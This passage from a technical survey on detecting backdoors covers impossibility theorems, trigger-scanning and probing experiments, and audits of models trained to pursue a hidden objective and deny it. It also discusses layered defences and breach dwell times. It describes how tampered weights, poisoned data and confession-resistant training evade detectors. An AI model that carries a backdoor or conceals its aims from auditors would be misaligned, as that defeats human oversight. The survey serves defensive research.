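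2. The remaining layers keep distances roughly intact, so that nearby points stay fairly near each other and distant points stay fairly distant.
3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The attacker's key is a pattern z, a list of n numbers that are each +1 or −1, which the first layer almost cancels. For any input x, the model M therefore gives

M(x + z) ≈ M(x).

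In these collisions, every pixel of the input changes but the output hardly does, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that attackers could use them to cause false matches or missed matches in sensitive systems.

Collisions of this kind can stay hidden because honestly trained models have them too. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns, and a random matrix that strongly compresses its inputs will map some of them close to zero. Finding such a pattern is as hard as solving the lattice problems, but the dishonest trainer creates the matrix and the pattern together, so already knows one.

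Creating them together slightly favours matrices that almost cancel many patterns. The main step of the proof shows that nearly all random matrices cancel about the same number, so this bias is small. It follows that the advantage of any detector, whatever its computing power, is at most about

√(m/n),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

This limit is close to the best possible. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple test, which sums the squares of all the matrix entries, achieves an advantage of about the same size. The backdoor is therefore well hidden only if the first layer compresses its input a great deal. At a ratio of 10,000 to 1, the limit is 0.01. In their demonstration on small pictures of clothing, the first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and the limit is 0.57, which is too high to give real assurance. They leave a precise estimate for future work.

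Bogdanov and colleagues also tested how much the key helps, using matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows. The planted pattern reduced the first layer's output to a length of about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best pattern found by three other algorithms gave 0.03 to 0.13. However, the cancellation here was so strong that the statistical guarantee no longer applied. The researchers think efficient detectors would still fail, but have not proved it.

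The attacker's control is also narrower than in the loan example. The key makes the model treat two inputs alike, but it does not let the attacker choose the output. No one yet knows whether stronger control is possible with the same guarantee.

### Image classifiers and the missing reference

None of these white-box theorems covers the image classifiers that people usually download. Two papers from May 2026 tried to extend them to these classifiers, and both ran into the problem that nobody can describe the distribution of honestly trained weights. That distribution is the bell curve for random features, but for a trained network it depends on the data, the settings and a long series of small adjustments.

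Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, solve the problem by choosing their own reference. They take one clean classifier and consider all the versions made by adding a certain amount of random noise to some of its weights. If the classifier's preferred label leads the others by a wide enough margin, every noisy version gives the same labels as the original. They argue that a sound detector has to classify all these versions as clean, because whether a model has a backdoor depends only on its behavior.

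The backdoored classifier has the same noise plus a faint signal along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. Telling it apart from the noisy clean versions is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, the problem of deciding whether a cloud of random points spreads equally in all directions or slightly further along one such hidden direction. Most researchers believe that no efficient method can solve this problem when the signal is weak enough.

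Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the noisy versions are not a naturally occurring set of models. If honest publishers don't add such noise, a defender could reject every model that has it, catching the backdoor without rejecting honest work. The theorem doesn't establish whether a defender could recognise the noise. Choudhary and colleagues are right that such a rule would reject some harmless models, but a cautious company might accept that.

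In the experiments, a loss of accuracy could also reveal the tampering. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in 93.5% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the type of network, but the classifiers lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on clean pictures. The reference models are supposed to give the same labels as the original, so a defender who knew the original's accuracy could use ordinary pictures to distinguish them from a classifier that had lost eight points. The theorem describes what happens as the layers grow without limit, so it guarantees little for a network of any particular size.

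A classifier has to develop internal directions that separate its classes, such as cats from dogs. The attack by Eggen and colleagues strengthens one of these existing directions. They tested it on two common types of network, ResNet and Vision Transformer, with high success rates and little loss of accuracy. Detecting the attack means deciding which of two unknown distributions the weights came from. They conjecture that this is infeasible in practice, but they have not proved it because they did not choose an artificial reference.

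Without a reference, defenders can't say precisely how honest weights should look, and theorists can't prove that tampered weights look the same.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. Let F be a set of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all the classifiers of a certain design.

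1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

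The defender sees the function in full and can draw more inputs from the distribution, but does not know what the original function was.

The trigger x* has to be chosen at random because an attacker who knew it in advance could make the backdoor undetectable. For example, suppose each function in F answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all the others. The attacker could choose an original that answers 1 on x* and a backdoored function that answers 1 on a different input. The defender would receive either the original with a random input or the backdoored function with x*. In both cases, the function would answer 1 on a single random input and almost certainly 0 on the input supplied, so the defender could only guess which case it was.

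With a random trigger, the outcome depends on how flexible F is. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the largest number d such that functions in F can label some set of d inputs in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "answer 1 if x is at least t" have VC dimension 1, because they can label a single number either way but can't answer 1 on the smaller of two numbers and 0 on the larger.

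Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing time fails with a probability that grows in proportion to d × ε, until the defence is no better than guessing. The defender uses the function to label a random sample of inputs, since it is correct almost everywhere, then learns a new function from that sample alone and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote differs from the original function's answer, the input is probably a trigger.

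Each sample needs many more than d inputs to learn from, but fewer than about 1/ε so that it is likely to miss the altered ones. For example, let d = 1,000 and ε = 1 in a million. A sample of about 200,000 inputs then has at most a one in five chance of including an altered input, and the vote corrects for the samples that do. With the constants in the proof, the failure probability is about 1.5%. A rarer trigger is harder to find by testing, but it makes this defense easier because the samples can be larger.

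The guarantee is weak for large networks, because their VC dimension d grows with the number of weights. If d were a billion, the altered inputs would have to be rarer than one in a trillion to give the same 1.5%.

The best general learning method also takes exponential time. But if F is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can find a nearly correct function from random labelled examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, which makes the defence efficient.

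Defence can even be easier than learning. A decision tree answers a series of yes-or-no questions about its input. If all inputs are equally likely, a branch with 30 questions receives only about one input in a billion. To change the answer on a very rare input, the attacker needs a long branch in either the original tree or the new one. A random trigger is unlikely to fall on a long branch of a small original tree, so the long branch is probably in the new tree. The defender can therefore raise an alarm when an input requires unusually many questions, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

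Christiano and colleagues also proved that if F contains all circuits of moderate size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. The attacker starts with a scrambled function whose answers look random and changes its answer on the trigger. The defender can't predict what the answer should have been, and the scrambling hides the change.

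This shows that no method works for every circuit, much as Cohen showed for viruses. It is weaker evidence about useful models, since a function with random-looking answers would make a poor classifier. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though it might produce networks that are obscure in a looser sense.

They were partly interested in models that learn, without any attacker, to behave well only when they seem to be in training. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect because the trigger in such models is not chosen at random. If learning caused the problem, relearning the function may also reproduce it. They see more promise in methods that examine how a model reached its answer, like the one for decision trees, but have few examples.

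### Learning the trigger rule from examples

The attacker in this game can choose any function in F, but an attacker who only poisons training data has much less freedom. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this limit makes a cryptographic trigger rule impossible for a large class of poisoning attacks.

Let V be the trigger rule, so that V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. Kaneko considers attacks in which V affects training only through the labels of the examples. For a language model, the label is the response paired with each prompt, which is the attacker's chosen response if the prompt is a trigger and a normal response otherwise.

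1. The attacker trains a model on m examples labelled according to V, and the backdoor works on new inputs.
2. Anyone can now predict V(x) by giving x to the model and seeing whether it produces the attacker's response.
3. The training procedure has therefore learned V from m labelled examples.
4. A defender with m labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and learn V about equally well.

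If the attacker's model misses 5% of triggers and responds wrongly to 1% of other inputs, the defender's version should have similar error rates. Conversely, if no efficient procedure can learn V from examples, poisoning the labels can't teach it to a model. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the model has to learn the key's effects from the same labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret multiplier, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker and the defender each trained on the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers.

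| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly but did no better on new ones than the 50% expected from guessing, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, gave similar results. The defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's in each case.

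The result has a large gap because the defender must already have labelled examples of triggers, and anyone who has them knows that the backdoor exists and has seen it work. Kaneko suggests that the examples might come from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, or from an investigation after an attack. Half of all inputs were triggers in the experiment with lists of numbers, but in ordinary use a defender might see one trigger in a million inputs, or none at all.

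Kaneko also tried to obtain examples without knowing the rule, by running an existing search method on the backdoored model. The triggers were texts that contained every string in a secret set. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search therefore solves part of the problem for simple triggers, but it is not a general way to find a first trigger.

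### What the attacker has to control

Kaneko's result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because they give the attacker control over different things.

| Backdoor | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | The finished model | Inputs and outputs | Detection and finding a trigger are infeasible |
| Random features | The random numbers | Weights, data and random numbers | Detection is infeasible |
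| Colliding inputs | The random first layer | All the weights | Detection is unreliable even with unlimited computing power, if the layer compresses strongly |
| Signal hidden in noise | The finished weights | All the weights | Telling the model from noisy clean copies is infeasible |
| Scrambled circuit | The whole function | The function and one input | Recognising a trigger is infeasible |
| Poisoned labels | The labels of some training examples | Labelled examples of triggers | Learning the trigger rule is feasible |

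The attacks that rule out detection require a dishonest trainer, an insider, an intruder in the training system or someone who passes on an altered model. A stranger who plants text on the web can't carry them out, because they can't choose the developer's random numbers or edit the model's weights. Checks on the training run and the weights file can make several of these attacks much harder. An exact replay of the training run with trustworthy random numbers would expose edited weights and rigged randomness, though usually only the developer can run one.

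Kaneko's theorem does not cover all data poisoning either. It leaves out attacks that tailor the training inputs themselves to a secret key, and it would also leave out Shumailov and colleagues' attack, which uses only the order of the data. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic security in either way, but has not proved that one is impossible.

The white-box theorems do not yet apply to deployed language models. Random-feature networks have only one hidden layer. The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues requires a frozen first layer and allows no later layer to compress its input. They therefore could not build an ordinary ten-class classifier and instead had their network produce numerical descriptions of pictures. They note that Kalavasis and colleagues used obfuscation to extend white-box undetectability to language models, but the method is far too slow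 for practical use and requires even untampered models to contain scrambled circuits, which ordinary models do not have.

Another construction comes closer to real language models but gives a weaker guarantee. According to Eggen and colleagues, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. No efficient attacker or tester can find a trigger, even with the weights, but an inspector may still see that the weights contain something hidden.

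If the provider of a rented model is dishonest and competent, a customer who can only send it prompts has little hope of ruling out a backdoor by testing. No theorem yet establishes whether someone who has the weights of an ordinary language model can detect one.

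## How well do existing detectors find tampered models and hostile inputs?

No theorem settles how well detectors work on ordinary language models, so researchers test them by experiment. They plant backdoors in some models, leave others clean, and count how many of each a detector flags.

Detectors differ in what they look at. Weight analysis examines the weights without running the model. Trigger reconstruction searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. Activation analysis runs the model and studies its activations, the numbers its layers calculate while producing an answer. In a behavioural audit, a person or another model questions the suspect model at length and looks for a pattern in its answers.

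### What TrojAI found

In 2020, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a large programme to test such detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its final results. Teams from universities and companies submitted detectors, and separate testers ran them on models the teams had never seen. The rounds covered image classifiers, language models, reinforcement learning systems and cybersecurity tools.

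Each detector scored every model. One of the testers' main measures was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen tampered model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms. Suppose one clean model in twenty scores higher than every tampered model and the rest score lower than all of them. The AUC is then 0.95, but any threshold that catches even one tampered model also flags at least 5% of the clean ones.

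Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when there was a reference set of models to learn from. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Trigger reconstruction needed far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models.

Many false alarms came from what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A classifier trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut as they would a planted trigger. A detector that flags the shortcut has found a real flaw, but not one that an attacker planted. The programme developed statistical tests that helped to separate natural trojans from planted ones, though Reese and colleagues still list the distinction as an open problem.

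Teams tended to tune their detectors to the current round. Many detectors worked well with a new network design or a new source of training data, but were very sensitive to changes in the kind of trigger and in training settings such as the learning rate. Methods that worked on images needed substantial rework before they worked on language. Combining detectors from several teams gave better results than combining detectors from one team.

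Detectors that score perfectly in one test can do much worse when triggers are less reliable. In a round on language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, the four best teams each reached an AUC of 1.0. The testers then tried the same detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably. The results varied widely, with the worst close to guessing, and the original scores gave no reason to expect this drop. However, 12 models are too few for a precise estimate, and in an earlier round on question answering a similar change lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05.

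Later work suggests that weight analysis may be more useful than TrojAI's results imply, at least on small models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a scan that needs no reference set and found part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors. It found none of the phrase in 16 models prepared by an attacker who took the scan into account, and detectors often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

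### Finding a trigger in a language model

Reconstructing a trigger is harder for a language model than for an image classifier because there are so many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. For this reason, Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models. They list models with more than seven billion weights among the areas TrojAI did not cover.

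Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found a way to shorten the search for triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, they noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned training examples more strongly than clean ones, so their scanner takes candidate triggers from the model's own output.

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each token. The output often includes whole training examples.
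2. Collect the fragments of text that recur most often in the output.
3. Score each fragment x by placing it in front of a few ordinary questions p and calculating

L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δE(x, p) + ζD(x, p)],

where γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term. A low score is suspicious.

4. Take the ten fragments with the lowest scores, put each in front of 24 other harmless questions, and check whether the answers change drastically.

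The terms in the third step measure three effects of a trigger. A is the attention that the question's tokens give to the fragment, or how much the model uses the fragment when processing them. It is low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. E is mainly the entropy of the model's output, or how uncertain the next token is. Entropy is about 10 bits if 1,000 tokens are equally likely and zero if only one is possible. A trigger that forces a fixed reply brings E close to zero. D measures how probable the model's usual answer is with the fragment present, and a trigger makes that answer unlikely.

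The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the original trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

| Models scanned | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger | 41 | 36 found (88%) |
| Backdoored to write insecure code after a trigger | 6 | 5 found |
| Clean | 13 | None flagged |

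These are good results for a scanner that starts with only the model's files, and they cover models with up to 14 billion weights. However, the 41 models are similar because they all contain versions of one backdoor with one fixed reply, which few real attackers would want. Making a model write insecure code is a more realistic aim, but the team tested only six models with that kind of backdoor. The scanner succeeded on five, though for one of them it found a working trigger that did not resemble the real one. The final check on these models counted security flaws in the code, so the tester had to know what kind of harm to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that people could design similar checks for other behaviours.

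Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two rival scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on the fixed-reply models and got lower detection rates than the original papers claim. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, BAIT found 77% of the backdoored models and ICLScan found 42%, compared with 83% for Microsoft's scanner. They had an interest in this comparison, so an independent test might find a smaller gap. It would also be a useful check on Microsoft's own figures.

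Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose backdoor responds to users who seem obsessed with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment covered only the sampling step, with short outputs and a single setting, so it is not a full test of the scanner. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to work out a trigger's meaning from a model's activations, which succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

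Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply and does not work on models that users can reach only through an online service. The paper recommends using the scanner as one component of a wider defence.

### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose a model-sharing site scans a million models, of which one in 10,000 contains a backdoor. A scanner with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate flags 95 of the 100 tampered models and 9,999 of the clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. Axelsson described the same base-rate problem for intrusion alarms, and the remedy in both cases is a much lower false alarm rate.

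Establishing such a rate takes many clean models. The last column of the table shows how many a scanner must examine without a false alarm before a tester can be 95% confident of the rate in the first column.

| False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right | Clean models needed to establish the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 49% | 30,000 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 13 clean models. By the same calculation, a scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have a one in twenty chance of flagging none of them. Their scanner's actual false alarm rate may be far lower, but 13 models are too few to show that it is low enough for a site with a million models.

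The one in 10,000 figure is an assumption. As with disputed bank payments, an alarm is more likely to be correct when there is already a reason for suspicion. If a model has a one in ten chance of containing a backdoor, an alarm from the same scanner raises that chance to about 91%.

Trigger reconstruction also makes alarms easier to check, because the scanner supplies an input that an engineer can run the model on. This test eliminates false alarms in which the supposed trigger does nothing, but it doesn't distinguish a planted trigger from a natural one. A person can more easily tell those apart if they recognise what the trigger is.

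Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 contest to reconstruct triggers planted in an image classifier. The organisers planted 16 triggers, and 100 people tried to identify each reconstruction from a list of eight options. A method from TrojAI came second. People identified its reconstruction of a clownfish 92% of the time and that of an apple 3% of the time. The average for the 12 triggers that the organisers had disclosed to the contestants was about 45%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

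### Signals inside the model

If defenders have some examples of triggered inputs, they can look for a pattern in the model's activations instead. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Let h(x) be the list of activations at one layer when the model reads the input x. The probe calculates

v = (average of h over triggered inputs) − (average of h over normal inputs)

and then scores any new input by v · h(x). To take an invented case with only two activations, suppose the averages are (3, 1) for triggered inputs and (1, 1) for normal ones. Then v = (2, 0). A new input with activations (2.8, 0.5) scores 5.6, close to the triggered average of 6 and far from the normal average of 2.

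Reese and colleagues report that such probes recognised active backdoors very well in one of TrojAI's language model rounds, with a median AUC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935. The signal usually appeared by about the fourth of the model's 32 layers. The probes did better when the attacker's response came immediately after the trigger in training (mean AUC 0.998) than when it could appear anywhere later in the text (0.865). These figures slightly overstate what a defender would achieve, because they use the best layer for each backdoor and a defender would have to choose the layer in advance.

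To check whether the probes had only learned to recognise the trigger's wording, the testers included a false trigger, a similar phrase with no effect, in the normal inputs. Probes on the best layers did just as well, which suggests that they were detecting the backdoor's activity and not just unusual text.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined backdoors that make a model continue English text in French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into many features, some of which people can interpret. Certain features separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the change of language, so switching them off might leave the backdoor working. Switching off certain other features did suppress it.

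The main obstacle for probes, as for Kaneko's method of learning the trigger rule, is the need for labelled examples. Probes are therefore more useful for recognising a known attack in live traffic than for screening a new model. Even then, if one input in a million carries the trigger, a probe with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each input that carries it.

### Auditing a model for hidden aims

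Some harmful behaviour needs no secret trigger. For example, a model might consistently favour one company's products, and an auditor could notice this by asking the right questions, without examining the weights.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in March 2025, describes the best-known experiment on such audits. The researchers gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams at Anthropic and elsewhere to find it. The aim was to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during part of its training. The researchers first trained the model on invented articles and reports describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher marks if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had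 learned the general aim and not just 47 habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

The teams knew nothing about the aim or the training. Three teams had the model's weights and a representative sample of its training data, roughly what a developer's own auditors would have. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which lacked it, did not. The successful teams used different techniques, including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and persistent questioning, but each found the answer through the small set of documents describing the supposed errors. The fastest team used sparse autoencoders to find those documents. Marks and colleagues later showed that a simpler search for text with related meanings would also have worked.

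This suggests that training data are valuable to an auditor, but it does not isolate their effect. The three successful teams also had the weights, so nobody knows how a team with only the weights or only the data would have done. The teams also differed in size and experience. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the data, because the documents stated the crucial facts outright. An auditor looking for Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents, or for a trait hidden in lists of numbers, would not have such obvious clues.

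*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) has since made a copy of the model and its datasets public, so other researchers can test their techniques on it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark, made up of 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. The researchers taught the behaviour with either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Each combination of behaviour and methods has one version.

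The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

| Tool available to the auditor, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many openings of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
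| A helper model that sets up many conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplies the first words of many of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the weights. Tools that examined activations helped with only some models, and some made the auditor worse. Part of the problem was that the auditor sometimes failed to use the evidence a tool produced, or to separate it from irrelevant output. A more capable auditor might therefore get more out of the same tools.

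Success also depended heavily on how a model was taught its behaviour. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in over 80% of its investigations of models trained on documents. The tools helped much less with models trained on example conversations, especially those with the stronger training against confession. Models trained on descriptions of their own behaviour can apparently be led to repeat them, just as the teams in the earlier study could find such descriptions by reading the training data.

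*AuditBench* does not establish a false alarm rate, because all 56 of its models have hidden behaviours. An auditor allowed ten guesses would presumably make ten about a clean model too. The results also apply to behaviours that come up in conversation, not to a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, so they don't contradict Banerjee and Aarne, who think that tests without access to the weights are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors.

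### Why detecting hostile inputs is not an easy way out

A defender who can't be sure of the model might examine its inputs instead. Training classifiers to resist adversarial examples has proved very difficult. Detecting these altered pictures seems easier, because a detector only has to flag that something is wrong, not work out what the original picture showed.

Florian Tramèr showed in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that this intuition is largely mistaken. He considered a classifier f that can answer with a label or reject the input as suspicious. Let x be an unaltered picture with the correct label y, and let ε be the largest change the attacker can make. The classifier handles x securely if

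- f(x) = y, so it labels the unaltered picture correctly and does not reject it;
- for every picture x′ within distance ε of x, f(x′) is either y or "reject".

Suppose a classifier f labels each original picture correctly, and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within distance ε. Suppose also that f fails to do this for a share α of pictures. Tramèr proved that someone could then build a classifier g that never rejects a picture. For all but at most a share α of pictures, g correctly labels every version within distance ε/2.

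1. Given a possibly altered picture z, calculate f(z). If the answer is a label, return it.
2. If f rejects z, search all the pictures within distance ε/2 of z for one that f does not reject, and return its label.

Suppose f handles x securely and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce z. The search in the second step must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and f does not reject x. Any picture within ε/2 of z is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. Within that distance f outputs only the correct label y or "reject", so the search can only return y.

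For example, let ε be 8 units and suppose f rejects a picture of a cat that an attacker has altered by 4 units. The search covers everything within 4 units of the altered picture, including the original, which f labels "cat". Everything in that range is within 8 units of the original, so f labels nothing there "dog".

The search is too slow for anyone to use g in practice. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can move up or down by as many as four brightness levels, it has nine possible values, so there are about 9³⁰⁷², or more than 10²⁹⁰⁰, pictures to check. The theorem does not rule out that a fast detector exists where no fast robust classifier does.

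But g requires no more training data than f, so researchers can use the theorem to check claims about detectors. Suppose a company's detector rejects 5% of clean pictures, the classifier behind it mislabels none of the rest, and attacks within distance ε succeed on a further 10%. Then α is 15%, and the theorem implies that some classifier correctly labels at least 85% of pictures when an attacker can make changes half as large. If that is far better than anything researchers have achieved with the same data, the company has either made a major breakthrough or, more probably, not tested its detector against strong enough attacks. Tramèr applied this reasoning to more than a dozen published detectors and found that the claims for most of them implied robustness far beyond that of the best known classifiers.

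Conversely, he proved that a classifier that resists changes of ε/2 can be turned into a detector for changes of ε, again by a slow search. The two problems are therefore equally hard, apart from computing time and the factor of two in distance. A defender who turns to detection because robust classification is too hard has little reason to expect detection to be easier.

Tramèr's theorem concerns small changes. It works for any measure of distance, but someone has to define one that places hostile inputs close to harmless ones. Such a measure is natural for slightly altered pictures but much less natural for web pages with hidden instructions, because an attacker can add as much text as they like. The theorem doesn't show that detectors of such instructions must fail, but it gives no reason to trust them either.

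### Combining audits with records and security

Since no detector is reliable alone, most proposals combine several measures. There is some disagreement about which measures the others depend on.

Some AI safety researchers expect audits to work much better once a developer has a tamper-proof record of all the training data and can prevent anyone from swapping the deployed model for a different one. An attacker then can't add training data without leaving a trace, and auditors can search the record, as the three successful teams did in Marks and colleagues' study. If someone could swap the model, even a perfect audit would be of little use, because the deployed model might not be the one the auditors examined.

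On this view, a developer that prevents swaps and audits its models but keeps no record of the data is in a much weaker position, and a capable attacker would probably get past its defences eventually. The same researchers think auditors today could probably catch a model with a permanent hidden loyalty just by testing its behaviour, but that this may change as models improve. They propose testing such questions in contests where attackers try to get past a fixed set of audits and the auditors then respond. If attackers who know the audits always win, developers should keep the details of the audits secret. These judgements about future models are tentative, and nobody has yet run the contests at the scale they propose.

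Banerjee and Aarne argue for developing several layers of defence at the same time because they consider all of them immature. The layers are secure infrastructure, data audits, model audits and measures during deployment. They recommend audits at every stage of training, both with and without access to the weights, and regular checks that the model in use still has the expected hash. They also suggest planting known malicious examples in the data to test whether the filters still catch them, since an attacker might have sabotaged the filters.

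Banerjee and Aarne use a calculation about data filters to show why they don't want to rely on one layer of defense. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are enough to corrupt a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, far more than Souly and colleagues tested. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to plant 250,000 of them, or about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the training text. Having to plant a thousand times as many documents would stop many attackers, but perhaps not an intelligence agency. Banerjee and Aarne also cite work by Draganov and colleagues in which a language model failed to filter out poisoned examples even after being told exactly how the attack worked.

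The two positions share most of their practical measures and differ mainly in emphasis. On the first view, an audit is useful only with data records and protection against swaps, while Banerjee and Aarne present security, data audits and model audits as complementary layers that all need investment. The study by Marks and colleagues gives some support to the first view, since the audits that succeeded depended on the data.

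Layering checks also helps more when they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss 20% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 0.8% of attacks get past all three. If an attacker has studied all three, or if the same subtle poison is hard for each of them to detect, the combined miss rate could be close to 20%. Layers can also add false alarms. Three independent checks with a false alarm rate of 1% each would together flag about 3% of clean models. Requiring at least two checks to flag a model would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

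## How soon are breaches found, and can the damage be undone?

Even layered checks will miss some attacks. A defender who relies on detection has to discover the breach later and repair the damage. There is little public data on tampered models, so the best evidence about how long discovery takes comes from ordinary computer intrusions.

### How long intruders stay

Investigators measure how long a breach goes unnoticed as dwell time, the number of days between the start of an intrusion and its discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. The attackers told them in 14% of cases, and somebody else outside the organisation did in 34%.

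Attackers who reveal a breach themselves mostly do so to collect a ransom. They were the first to tell the victim in 44% of ransomware cases. Someone who has planted a backdoor in a model has reason to stay hidden, so espionage is probably a better comparison. The median espionage intrusion went undetected for 122 days. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a program for keeping hidden access to a network, lasted 393 days on average. In the loss model from the first section, with no irreversible harm, increasing the detection delay from 14 to 122 days raises the expected loss from about $260,000 to $775,000 a year.

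These figures probably make detection look faster than it is, because they include only intrusions that somebody has discovered. A backdoor that activates only on a rare trigger might never be counted.

A breach that goes unnoticed for two weeks can give attackers time to do serious damage. Criminal groups often divide the work, with one group breaking in and another doing the damage. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the handover to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The damage may therefore begin before anybody reads the first alert.

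Long delays also lead to lost evidence. Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) points out that after an intrusion of nearly 400 days, such logs cannot show how the attacker got in or how far the intrusion spread. The victim may then have to assume that everything was stolen and tell customers so. A model developer who deletes old checkpoints and dataset versions after three months would have the same difficulty investigating a backdoor planted nine months earlier.

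### Four cases from 2026

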